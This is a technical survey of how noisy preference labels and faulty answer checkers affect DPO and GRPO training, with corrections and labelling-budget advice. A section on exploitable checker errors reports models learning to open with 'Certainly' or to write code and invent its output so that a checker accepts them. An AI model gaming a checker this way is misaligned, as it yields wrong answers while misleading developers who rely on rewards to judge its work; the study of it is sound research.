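If labels are flipped at random with probability ε, a corrected DPO loss multiplies the loss for the given label by 1 − ε, subtracts ε times the loss for the reverse label, and divides the result by 1 − 2ε. Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on clean labels. Let L be the DPO loss for the correct label and M the loss for the reverse label. Before the division, the contribution is (1 − ε)L − εM when the given label is correct, which has probability 1 − ε, and (1 − ε)M − εL when it is wrong, which has probability ε. In the average, the M terms cancel and the L terms add up to (1 − 2ε)L, so dividing by 1 − 2ε gives L. The method requires the developer to know the flip rate, which must be the same for every pair.

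**Modelling the flips** is a third option. The developer keeps p as the model's estimate of the true preference and calculates how likely the observed label is after possible flips:

−ln[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)].

Wang and colleagues arrived at this loss, apart from a constant, and named it UDPO. Xu and colleagues use the same formula in FA-DPO, but estimate a separate ε for each pair. The estimate depends on how long the responses are, how predictable their wording is, and how far apart the model ranks them. If it exceeds 0.5, training pushes the model towards the rejected response instead.

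**Dr. DPO**, introduced by Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, needs no estimate of the flip rate. It gives less weight to pairs whose labels have a low probability, p, under the model, and a setting called β′ controls how much less. At the default of β′ = 1, the loss is −ln of the average p. The method relies on the model usually being right when its preference differs from the label, so it could give too little weight to correct labels on difficult questions, where the model has most to learn.

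The table compares the losses for ε = 0.16. The last two columns show how hard a single label pushes the model when the model's preference strongly contradicts or strongly matches the label. The Dr. DPO values use an assumed average p of 0.75.

| Loss | Fitted difference (true value 3) | Push when p = 0.05 | Push when p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.44 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| cDPO | 0.89 | 0.79 | −0.11 |
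| rDPO | 3.00 | 1.19 | 0.29 |
| UDPO | 3.00 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Dr. DPO | No limit | 0.06 | 0.06 |

rDPO and UDPO have the same ideal outcome but reach it differently. rDPO pushes the model hard towards every label, including the wrong ones, and relies on the correct labels to outweigh them, which may not happen with a small dataset. UDPO largely ignores labels that contradict a confident model.

Because Dr. DPO lacks this limit, its default setting would, with unlimited data, drive the model towards certainty about whatever most annotators chose. That helps with factual questions but would erase a real split in taste. UDPO carries a similar risk if the developer sets ε too high. Wang and colleagues' proof that overestimating the flip rate does no harm assumes that one response is always truly better. If 70% of people really prefer a blunt answer and the developer assumes 30% of labels are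 flipped, UDPO treats the whole minority as mistaken and the fitted preference for bluntness approaches 100%.

### How well the corrections work

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of these losses under random flips. The table gives each loss's average win rate against the SFT model, as judged by GPT-5, for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B, each trained on dialogues and on summaries. IPO, an older alternative to DPO, aims for a fixed margin between the two responses and doesn't model flips.

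| Loss | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.7% | 69.7% | 59.7% |
| cDPO | 73.7% | 68.0% | 59.8% |
| IPO | 81.5% | 79.3% | 69.9% |
| rDPO | 84.3% | 79.5% | 75.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 84.5% | 82.6% | 75.8% |
| UDPO | 86.3% | 85.0% | 76.8% |

Label smoothing didn't help on average, as the calculation suggests. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) also found little benefit for reward models. On new pairs from the same source as the training data, smoothing changed a small reward model's accuracy from 68.8% to 68.5%, and from 72.1% to 71.5% when the model was trained on ten times as much data.

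With 40% of labels flipped, the other corrections beat DPO by at least 15 points. They didn't restore all of the performance, because no loss function can replace the information that flips destroy. Their ranking also depends on the task. On summaries with 40% flips, Llama's win rate was 82.9% with Dr. DPO and 77.2% with UDPO. On another dataset, UltraFeedback, with no added flips, Dr. DPO beat DPO by less than half a point when used to train two models with 8 billion parameters.

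IPO's results suggest that not all the improvement comes from correcting for flipped labels. IPO does not correct for them, yet it beat DPO by about 10 points at flip rates of both 20% and 40%. DPO may simply overfit its training data, in which case any loss that reduces overfitting would look robust to flipped labels.

In an earlier experiment, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to complete film reviews positively, using 10,000 comparisons with 40% of the labels flipped. They scored each review for sentiment from 0 to 1.

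| Training | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| DPO, 40% flips | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| cDPO, 40% flips | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| rDPO, 40% flips | 0.99 | 0.00 |

A standard deviation of 0.32 is about what would result if 88% of the reviews were wholly positive and 12% wholly negative. The model usually did the task and sometimes did the opposite, rather than writing lukewarm reviews. The scores come from many different prompts, so they don't show whether the same prompt would produce both kinds of review. rDPO also had an advantage because the researchers had set the flip rate themselves, and developers rarely know it.

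Corrections that assume a uniform flip rate are unreliable when the errors depend on the item. In Xu's test on HH_Golden with 40% of labels flipped, rDPO ranked 56.8% of new pairs correctly, slightly fewer than ordinary DPO. FA-DPO ranked 98.8% correctly and won 78.6% of comparisons with the SFT model. This result is impressive, but the test suited FA-DPO because Xu and colleagues produced the flips with the same kind of formula that the method uses to detect them, and both formulas included length as a feature. Human mistakes may depend on things the method doesn't measure, such as whether the annotator understood the question.

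Another approach is to remove pairs that seem mislabeled. Liang and colleagues alternate between training with a more cautious loss and discarding the pairs with the highest loss. They report that deliberately flipping 40% of the labels lowered their win rates by no more than 4%. They also show why the ordinary DPO loss is poor at identifying errors. Wrong labels reliably have a higher loss than correct ones only late in training, when the model has already learned from the errors. If 30% of labels are wrong and people prefer the better response only 60% of the time, the model's probabilities must first come within 4 percentage points of their final values.

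Duan and colleagues changed the reward model itself so that it scores each response using a small number of active features and represents its own uncertainty. With 40% of labels wrong, it was up to 16.7% better than an ordinary reward model and performed about as well as one trained with 10% to 20% wrong labels.

### Errors that were there already

In most of these experiments, "0% flips" means the researchers flipped no labels themselves. The original labels still contain whatever errors the annotators made, as Wang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues note. Im and Li cite an estimated error rate of 25% to 30% for Anthropic's dialogues, and chose a different dataset for that reason.

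When experimenters flip preference labels at random, some of the flips correct labels that were already wrong. If 25% of the original labels are wrong, flipping 20% at random brings the error rate to 35%, and flipping 40% brings it to 45%. Experiments described as comparing 0%, 20% and 40% noise would then be comparing error rates of 25%, 35% and 45%. They would not measure the effect of the first 25 percentage points of error, which may matter most to a developer deciding how carefully to label.

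The existing error rate is uncertain. When Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried different assumed flip rates for rDPO on Anthropic's dialogues, 10% worked best, well below the estimate that Im and Li cite. But the best setting also depends on how much data the method has, so it isn't a measurement of the error rate.

Errors in the test labels distort the results too. Wu and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogues and measured how often it agreed with held-out labels from the same dataset.

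| Loss | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6% | 61.3% | 55.2% |
| rDPO | 64.4% | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 64.2% | 58.8% |

If a quarter of the test labels are wrong, a perfect model would score only 75%. Assuming the model's mistakes are unrelated to the label errors, DPO's measured 63.6% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 77%, and its 55.2% to about 60%. True accuracy would therefore have fallen by about 17 percentage points, twice the 8 in the table.

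Win rates avoid this problem, but they seem to be noisy. In the same study, GPT-4 compared the models' responses with the preferred responses in the dataset. Dr. DPO won 56.7% of these comparisons after training without added label flips and 61.7% after training with 40% of the labels flipped. Flipping labels is unlikely to have improved the model, so the difference probably reflects chance in training or in GPT-4's judgments. Gaps of a few points between methods may also be due to chance.

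## Wrong answer keys and faulty checkers in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no preference labels, but it relies on an answer key and a checker, and either can be wrong. A wrong answer in the key affects the grading of one question every time the model attempts it, while a faulty checker can misgrade responses to any question. Some researchers have reported large gains from training on wrong answers, and others have found that wrong answers do serious damage.

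### How GRPO scores a group of answers

The usual algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares a model's responses to the same question with each other. It repeats four steps:

1. The model generates a group of responses to a question.
2. The checker gives each response a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm calculates each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
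4. An update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12, and a model answers 12 four times, 15 three times and 20 once.

| Key and checker | Advantage of 12 | Advantage of 15 | Advantage of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key is 12 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Key is 12, but the checker also accepts 20 | +0.77 | −1.29 | +0.77 |
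| Key is 15 | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Key is 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the key is 15, training makes the correct answer less likely. If the key is 99, no response earns a reward, so the model learns nothing from the question. SFT, by contrast, can teach a wrong answer that the model would never have produced.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong key active if the model sometimes gives that answer and inactive if it never does. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems and varied the share of wrong keys. The active keys were wrong answers that the model had just generated, and the inactive ones were text it was unlikely to produce. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests, on which the model scored 24.8% before training.

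| Share of wrong keys | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

When 90% of the keys were inactive, the 80 remaining correct keys were enough for the model to gain 11 points, but it ended up worse than it started when 90% were active.

### When errors slow training and when they reverse it

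Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, developed a theory of how random checker errors affect GRPO. It uses two rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct responses that the checker accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses that it accepts. The difference between them is Youden's index:

J = TPR − FPR.

A perfect checker has a J of 1, and one that guesses at random has a J of 0. If J is negative, the checker is more likely to accept a wrong response than a correct one.

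Let p be the probability that the model answers a particular question wrongly. Correct responses earn an average reward of TPR and wrong ones an average of FPR, so the gap between them is J. GRPO divides this gap by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ(p). In the simplest version of the theory, p then changes over time as follows:

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ(p)) × p²(1 − p)².

Here η is the learning rate, and σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)), where q = TPR − Jp is the share of responses that earn a reward. Learning is slow when the model is almost always right or almost always wrong. Every other term is positive, so the direction depends only on J:

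- If J is above 0, wrong answers become rarer and p approaches 0.
- If J is 0, there is no systematic change.
- If J is below 0, wrong answers become more common and p approaches 1.

For any J above 0, the theory predicts that noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as long when J is 0.5, but their equation implies that the delay can be much longer. If the checker accepts 75% of correct responses and 25% of wrong ones, J is 0.5. The model then learns at half the normal speed when half of its responses are correct (p = 0.5), but at only about a ninth of the normal speed when 1% are correct (p = 0.01). A developer with a fixed budget might stop training long before the model reached the predicted end point.

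To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight responses per problem, and randomly changed some of the test results. The table shows average accuracy over five runs on 594 new problems after 1,410 training steps. Accuracy before training was about 12.8%.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
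| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results match all three predicted directions. They don't confirm that runs with positive J reach the same end point, because the accuracies of those runs still differed by up to six points when training stopped. Rad and colleagues take no position on what longer training would do.

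Of the two checkers with a J of 0.3, the one that rejected correct programs did less harm than the one that accepted wrong ones, and the equation may explain the difference. When 87% of a model's programs are wrong, the average at the start of training, the advantage gap is 1.55 with the checker that rejects correct programs and only 0.68 with the one that accepts wrong ones. The model trained with the first checker should therefore learn more than twice as fast early on. Later in training the order should reverse, because continuing to reject correct programs slows the removal of the last errors.

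The prediction of an equal end point also assumes that training has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the theory, adding such a penalty makes the final error rate depend on J, so noise changes the result.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that another model, Qwen3 8B, tolerated random errors well. They trained it on 374 Python problems and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of responses. Reversing a group reverses the sign of every advantage, so if it happens with probability f, the average advantage shrinks to 1 − 2f times its normal size. Average scores fell by less than one point at reversal rates up to 20% and by about two points at 30%, though the uncertainty allows for larger losses. Reversing results for individual responses seemed to do more damage. Unlike wrong answer keys, these errors were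 not tied to particular problems, because Plesner and colleagues decided afresh whether to reverse the results each time a problem came up.

### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

Real checkers make systematic errors. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers*. They found that rule-based math checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers in unexpected formats, while language models used as checkers mostly err by accepting wrong ones. On the MATH-500 test, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.90. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50.

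Both figures are well above 0, but J can change during training. Suppose a checker accepts any response that contains a certain word, and 1% of wrong responses contain it. J starts at 0.99. If the model learns to use the word every time, the checker will accept everything and J will fall to 0.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this with long decimal sums in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. When the checker accepted any response containing "Certainly", the models learned to open with that word and mostly still did the arithmetic, but their accuracy stopped improving too early. When the accepted word was "python", they began to write code and invent its output. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, their accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a perfect checker.

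Wrongly rejecting answers in a particular format mostly just delayed learning, because the models could switch to another format. Random errors had a similar effect. A developer who measured only J before training could not have predicted these different outcomes.

### The dispute over incorrect labels

The best-known evidence that RLVR can work with wrong answer keys comes from Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. They found a model's most common answer to each problem, kept the problems where this answer was apparently wrong, and used those answers as keys. They also tried rewarding responses at random and rewarding any response that put an answer in the required box. The table shows how much each reward improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, which started at 49.4%.

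| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct keys | 29.1 |
| Incorrect keys | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Format only | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues argued that training had mostly brought out an existing ability. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, even though it couldn't run the code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. Training with incorrect or random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. The same rewards rarely helped Llama and OLMo models.

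They offered two further explanations for the gain from incorrect keys. Many wrong answers were close to the correct ones, so the reward may have reinforced reasoning that was mostly sound. The model also had to state an answer clearly enough for the checker to extract it, so wrong keys may have partly rewarded correct formatting.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that many supposedly incorrect answer keys were correct, including 8 in an initial sample of 20. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the original key, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent expression. They then used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem, compared the keys with these lists using software and a second model, and inspected samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the data, leaving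 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

They trained the same Qwen model on these problems. It scored lower than a model trained on correct keys, by 9.0 percentage points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME competition problems and 8.5 on AMC problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for format. When the keys were random whole numbers, the model scored 6.7 to 27.8 points lower after training than before.

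The correct keys probably explain only a small part of Shao's 24.1-point gain, although Zhu and Kang conclude that the earlier results are invalid. When they varied the share of wrong keys, the average loss compared with clean data rose from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. If the loss grows evenly between those figures, making 16% of the keys correct would recover only about 1.5 points. The result also depends on when the models are compared, because the model trained on wrong keys peaked at about step 200 of 600 and then got worse.

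Shao and colleagues do not seem to have replied directly to Zhu and Kang. They revised their paper in February 2026, the month before Zhu and Kang's appeared. The new abstract omits the figure for incorrect keys but keeps the one for random rewards, which it attributes to clipping, a limit on how much one update can change the model. Clipping can favour responses the model was already likely to give. A summary of *Spurious Rewards* for its 2026 conference publication acknowledges that scores can rise "without teaching the model new reasoning skills".

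According to Gupta and Joshi, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that explanation, finding the clipping effect too small to guide learning. Another possibility is that the model had memorised the test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines how spurious rewards might trigger memorised answers.

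But memorised questions can't be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of one version of OLMo-2 from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The training prompts contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, with random text in place of the problem. Large gains are therefore possible without questions or answer keys, so a higher score after training on wrong keys doesn't show that the keys taught the model anything useful.

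### Human errors in database queries

Zhu and Kang also studied errors people had made in BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries that answer them. For a random sample of 600 items, one researcher proposed corrections, a second checked them, and a third helped settle two disagreements. They corrected 372 items, or 62%.

They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on either the original or the corrected items. A response earned the reward if its query returned the same result as the query in the answer key. They tested the models on a separate set of BIRD questions that another team had corrected. Models trained on the corrected data scored 5.7 to 12.1 percentage points higher than those trained on the original data.

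This is stronger evidence about ordinary labelling errors than the mathematics experiment, because the mistakes were real and the result held for five models from different developers. Most of these models were also much larger than those in the other experiments. The gain may differ in size on other datasets, since few have errors in 62% of their items. Some of the improvement could also come from the models learning conventions that the two teams of correctors shared, such as how to interpret an ambiguous question.

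### Whether the theory conflicts with the experiments

The equation in Rad's theory describes one question at a time, and a wrong key can give its own question a negative J even when the average across all questions is positive. This could explain why Zhu and Kang found lasting harm, even though the theory seems to imply that wrong keys should only slow training if the average J is positive.

Suppose half of the keys are wrong, and 40% of the model's wrong answers to those questions match the wrong key.

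| Questions | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct key | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong key | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

If these errors were random, with a J of 0.3 on every question, the model would slowly improve on all the questions. With keys that don't change, it should improve on half of the questions and get worse on the rest. If none of the model's answers to a question matched its wrong key, J would be 0 on that question and the model would learn nothing from it.

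This is an inference, since neither Rad and colleagues nor Zhu and Kang calculate J for individual wrong keys. Yang and colleagues draw a similar distinction between active and inactive keys, although they don't use J. Gupta and Joshi also reconcile the studies by separating random flips from wrong keys that match a model's own mistakes.

Learning carries over from one question to another, so calculating J for each question doesn't predict how well a model will do on new questions. In Yang's experiment with 50% wrong keys, accuracy at first rose similarly on questions with correct and wrong keys, and only later lagged on those with wrong keys. Training on the correct keys had apparently improved the model's reasoning in general.

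Wrong answers may carry over less, as with those in SFT reasoning data. This could explain why a model trained entirely on wrong keys did about as well as one rewarded for format, while Rad's model collapsed at a J of only −0.1. In Rad's experiment, every kind of broken program received a higher average reward than a working one, so a habit of writing broken code raised the model's expected reward on every problem.

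The theory also doesn't easily explain the damage from using random numbers as answer keys. The model would rarely match such a key, so J should be close to 0 and the model should barely change. One possible cause is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If one response out of 16 happens to match the key, its advantage is 3.9, so a few chance matches could have a large effect.

### Correcting the rewards

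If a developer knows the checker's error rates, the simplest correction replaces each reward r with

(r − FPR) / J.

The corrected reward averages 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Robust DPO uses the same idea to handle flipped preference labels. GRPO would cancel the correction when it rescales the rewards, so developers have to apply the correction after the rescaling. The method becomes unreliable as J approaches 0, because dividing by a small number magnifies random variation.

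An alternative called forward correction needs only the share of correct answers that the checker rejects. A developer can estimate this share during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a second checker. Gupta and Joshi describe one test in which the checker wrongly rejected certain formats, and forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, it gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward.

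Forward correction did not repair the damage from wrong keys. Zhu and Kang tested it with half the keys wrong and gave it the true error rate, which a developer would not normally know. They also tried four other GRPO variants that change how it scales updates, selects questions or limits changes to the model. None improved on ordinary GRPO by more than two points on all the tests, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points behind ordinary GRPO with correct keys. On the database queries, models trained with forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on corrected data.

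The per-question calculation suggests why. Egashira and colleagues point out that this kind of correction in effect changes the learning rate. In the example with half the keys wrong, dividing by the average J of 0.3 makes every update about three times larger, including those that push the model towards wrong answers. To reverse those updates, the developer would need to know which keys were wrong.

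Yang and colleagues try to identify the wrong keys during training. If the model's most common answer to a question stays the same over time and becomes more frequent, their method uses that answer as the new key. With 50% active wrong keys, this raised average accuracy from 35.5% to 41.9%. With 50% inactive wrong keys, accuracy rose from 36.1% to 44.9%, about the same as with only 10% wrong keys. Like RobustFT, which repairs labels before SFT, the method depends on the model already being right on most of the questions whose keys are replaced. With 90% active wrong keys, accuracy reached only 25.1%, roughly the model's starting accuracy.

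### More reward but fewer correct answers

With Zhu and Kang's wrong keys, the average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct keys, so a developer watching only the rewards might have thought the wrong keys were working well. The wrong keys were the model's own most common answers before training, so it could earn rewards by repeating its mistakes. Part of the difference therefore existed before training changed the model.

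The model's entropy, a measure of how varied its choice of words is, was also 9% lower on average than in training on correct keys. Its responses became shorter, averaging 932 tokens (words or word pieces) on AIME problems, compared with 1,343 after training on correct keys. Zhu and Kang describe this as a confirmation bias loop, in which the model earns rewards for answers it already tends to give and explores fewer alternatives.

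They didn't calculate response consistency, and low entropy in wording doesn't prove that the final answers agree. Better evidence comes from letting a model try each test problem several times and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. The model trained on wrong keys beat the original model when each had one attempt, but solved up to 6.1% fewer problems when each had several. This would happen if its attempts had become more alike, so that it more often repeated a mistake instead of finding the correct answer on another try.

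Rad's equations predict a similar pattern. The remaining wrong answers should become more evenly spread as they become rarer if J is positive, but wrong answers should concentrate on whichever was most common at the start if J is negative. If a model gives one wrong answer to a question 60% of the time and the right answer otherwise, training with a key that matches the wrong answer would push precision from 0.40 towards 0 and consistency from 0.52 towards 1.

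The same loop can develop without human mistakes if a model supplies its own answer keys. *Spurious Rewards* reports a gain of 27.1 points from training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority answers, which the researchers collected once, before training. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), a model trained on majority answers improved at first and then deteriorated rapidly. The accuracy of the majority answers had been falling before the collapse, and training remained stable when the researchers excluded the wrong ones.

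## How to spend a labelling budget

A developer can spend a fixed labelling budget on labels for more items, more labels per item, better annotators, or checks that remove bad labels. The best choice depends on whether the errors are random, what each item costs, and whether the labels are for training or testing.

### More items or more labels per item

The annotators in OpenAI's second summarisation project agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons, which implies a flip rate of ε = 0.168 if their errors were independent. When flips are random, training takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many items as it would with correct labels. At this flip rate the factor is 2.27, so a task that needs 10,000 correct labels needs about 22,700 labels from these annotators.

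The developer could instead collect three labels per item and keep the majority. The majority is wrong when at least two of the three annotators are wrong, which has probability

3ε² − 2ε³ = 0.075.

The factor then falls to 1.39, but each item requires three labels, which makes 4.2 labels for every correct label the task needs. Asking a third annotator only when the first two disagree gives the same majority for less money.

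| Method | Items | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| One label per item | 22,700 | 22,700 |
| Two labels, and a third if they differ | 13,900 | 31,600 |
| Three labels per item | 13,900 | 41,600 |

At any flip rate below one half, labelling new items once is more efficient than labelling each item three times and taking the majority vote. Depending on the flip rate, majority voting needs between 1.33 and 3 times as many labels for the same result, partly because it treats a 3–0 vote the same as a 2–1 vote.

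The calculation assumes that items are free. If preparing an item costs as much as c labels, single labelling costs 2.27(1 + c) and a majority of three costs 1.39(3 + c), so the majority is cheaper when c is above about 2.1. Chatbot responses cost almost nothing to generate, so single labels suit them, but a medical case that a doctor has to write probably deserves several labels. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) also concluded, from theory and experiments, that it is better to label many examples once when examples are cheap and labels are expensive, provided the annotators are good enough.

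When repeated labels are worth buying, it helps to concentrate them on disputed items. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024) simulated this using paraphrase judgments with 20 or 21 labels per item. Recruiting annotators until enough of them agreed gave a better balance of cost and accuracy than using a fixed number for every item. The chosen strategy still needed about 6.8 annotators per item, because people often disagree about what counts as a paraphrase.

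### Paying for better annotators

By the same formula, a label from an annotator with a flip rate of 0.075 is worth about 1.6 times as much as one from an annotator with a flip rate of 0.168. A label from an annotator with a flip rate of 0.10 is worth four times as much as one from an annotator with a flip rate of 0.30. These ratios are minimums, since using better annotators also reduces the number of items needed.

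The best labels to buy can depend on the budget when some errors are systematic rather than random. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) priced good labels at $1 and weak ones at $0.10, then fine-tuned models on different mixtures for five two-way classification tasks. With $64 or less, buying only weak labels worked best. Between $256 and $1,024 a mixture did best, and above that only good labels were worth buying. A likely reason is that a model with thousands of weak labels gains little from more of them, but still learns their systematic errors. The prices were arbitrary, so the thresholds won't carry over to other projects.

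### Systematic errors and test sets

Collecting more items or more labels per item won't correct a systematic error that the annotators share, such as a preference for copied summaries. The money has to go on something that changes the judgements, such as a clearer guideline, an expert, or annotators with a different background. Finding the problem can be cheap. If annotators get a certain kind of question wrong 10% of the time, an expert who rechecks 50 such questions has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one error.

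Test sets need more accurate labels than training sets because label errors distort a model's score. Suppose two models choose the better of two responses 95% and 90% of the time. Against labels with a flip rate of 0.168, they would score about 80% and 77%. Adding items would make these scores more precise but would not bring them closer to 95% and 90%. Using the majority of three labels for each item would raise the scores to 88% and 84%.

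If the aim is only to rank models, random errors matter less, because they usually leave the order intact. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. Other measures need many opinions on each item, especially when people legitimately disagree. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulated designs with 1 to 100 responses per item. Two of its measures, one of which compares whole distributions of answers, reached statistical significance with 1,000 responses in total. The best designs used only 10 items with 100 responses each, or 25 items with 40 each.

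As with test sets, it is often worth paying for a second opinion on an answer key for reinforcement learning, because a wrong key affects every attempt at its problem.

### What OpenAI found when it tested votes and filters

Stiennon and colleagues checked whether majority voting improved their labels. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, which implies a flip rate of 0.16. If everyone's errors were independent, a single annotator should agree with a researcher about 72% of the time and a majority of three about 79%. On comparisons with enough labels to test this, voting raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

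The vote therefore achieved most of the predicted gain. The shortfall could be due to chance, shared errors, or comparisons so close that three annotators are guessing as much as one. If the 77% figure is accurate, the majority's flip rate was about 0.10 instead of 0.075. Voting would then be even less efficient, using 4.7 labels for every correct label needed, compared with 2.4 for single labelling.

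The team usually collected one label per comparison to cover more comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, so spreading three labels over three comparisons instead of one would add a modest 1.7% or so. The vote test measured only the labels, not a reward model trained on them, so it doesn't show which choice would have produced the better model.

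Removing labels that seemed unreliable did not help. Annotators had recorded their confidence on a nine-point scale, and for each annotator the researchers found the confidence level above which labels should match the researchers' own 80% of the time. Labels below that level were less useful for training, but leaving them out made the reward model worse. Leaving out the annotators who agreed least with the researchers didn't improve it either.

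This is because, by the formula, a label with a flip rate of 0.30 carries about a third as much information as one with a flip rate of 0.168, which is still useful. Removing labels helps only when they are close to random or consistently wrong. The team did apply the confidence filter to the validation labels it used to choose between reward models, where accuracy matters more than quantity.

Discussion had a much larger effect on agreement than voting. Researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Some of that rise may come from one researcher giving way to another. Discussing every comparison would be far too slow for a training set but could be practical for a small test set.

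### Estimating who is reliable

A majority vote counts every annotator equally. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published an algorithm that estimates how reliable each annotator is, without knowing any correct answers:

1. Take the majority label as the provisional answer for each item.
2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy from how often they match the provisional answers.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to accurate annotators.
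4. Repeat the second and third steps, using the new probabilities, until the estimates settle.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each mark the same 100 responses as safe or harmful. Ana and Ben are right 90% of the time. Cara has misread the form and swaps the labels, so she is right only 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the expected results are as follows.

| Votes | Items | Correct by majority | Correct by Dawid–Skene |
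|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 17 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Only Cara differs | 65 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Ana and Ben differ, and Cara decides | 18 | 3.6 | 14.4 |
| Total | 100 | 84.6 | 95.4 |

In the first round, Ana and Ben each match the majority on 91 items and Cara on 35. A vote from an annotator with accuracy a multiplies the odds of the chosen label by a/(1 − a). For Cara this is 0.35/0.65, or 0.54, so her vote counts against the label she chose. When Ana and Ben differ, their votes cancel, and the algorithm picks the label that Cara rejected. After a few more rounds, the estimated accuracies settle at 90% for Ana and Ben and 20% for Cara. The majority vote, by contrast, is less accurate than Ana alone.

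If Cara were careless and right 60% of the time, the algorithm would choose the same labels as the majority. It would still be useful because it would give the 18 disputed labels a probability of only 60%, so the developer could send those items to someone else.

This example treats both kinds of mistake as equally common. The full algorithm estimates a separate error rate for each correct answer, so it can also detect an annotator who marks nearly everything safe. Its main weakness is that it assumes annotators err independently. If Ben and Cara used the same shortcut and Ana did not, the algorithm would probably rate Ana as the unreliable one. It also needs several labels per item.

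*REALM* avoids that requirement by estimating reliability while it fine-tunes the model. If a question has K possible answers and β is an annotator's reliability, the method sets the probability of the annotator's label to

β × (the model's probability for that label) + (1 − β)/K.

Training adjusts the model and every β together. Suppose a question has four options and the model gives the annotator's label a probability of 0.05. If β is 0.9, the label moves the model 64% as far as it would in ordinary SFT, but if β is 0.1, it moves the model only 2% as far. The model's predictions replace other annotators' labels, so one label per item is enough.

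The researchers tested this with Flan-T5, an older open model, on real labels from four datasets. The table gives the accuracy of the 250-million-parameter version.

| Dataset | One label: SFT | One label: REALM | All labels: SFT | All labels: majority | All labels: Dawid–Skene | All labels: REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack (personal attacks) | 84.7 | 92.4 | 84.6 | 84.9 | 91.6 | 93.5 |
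| WikiToxicity (toxic comments) | 63.7 | 67.8 | 70.8 | 66.6 | 69.9 | 73.1 |
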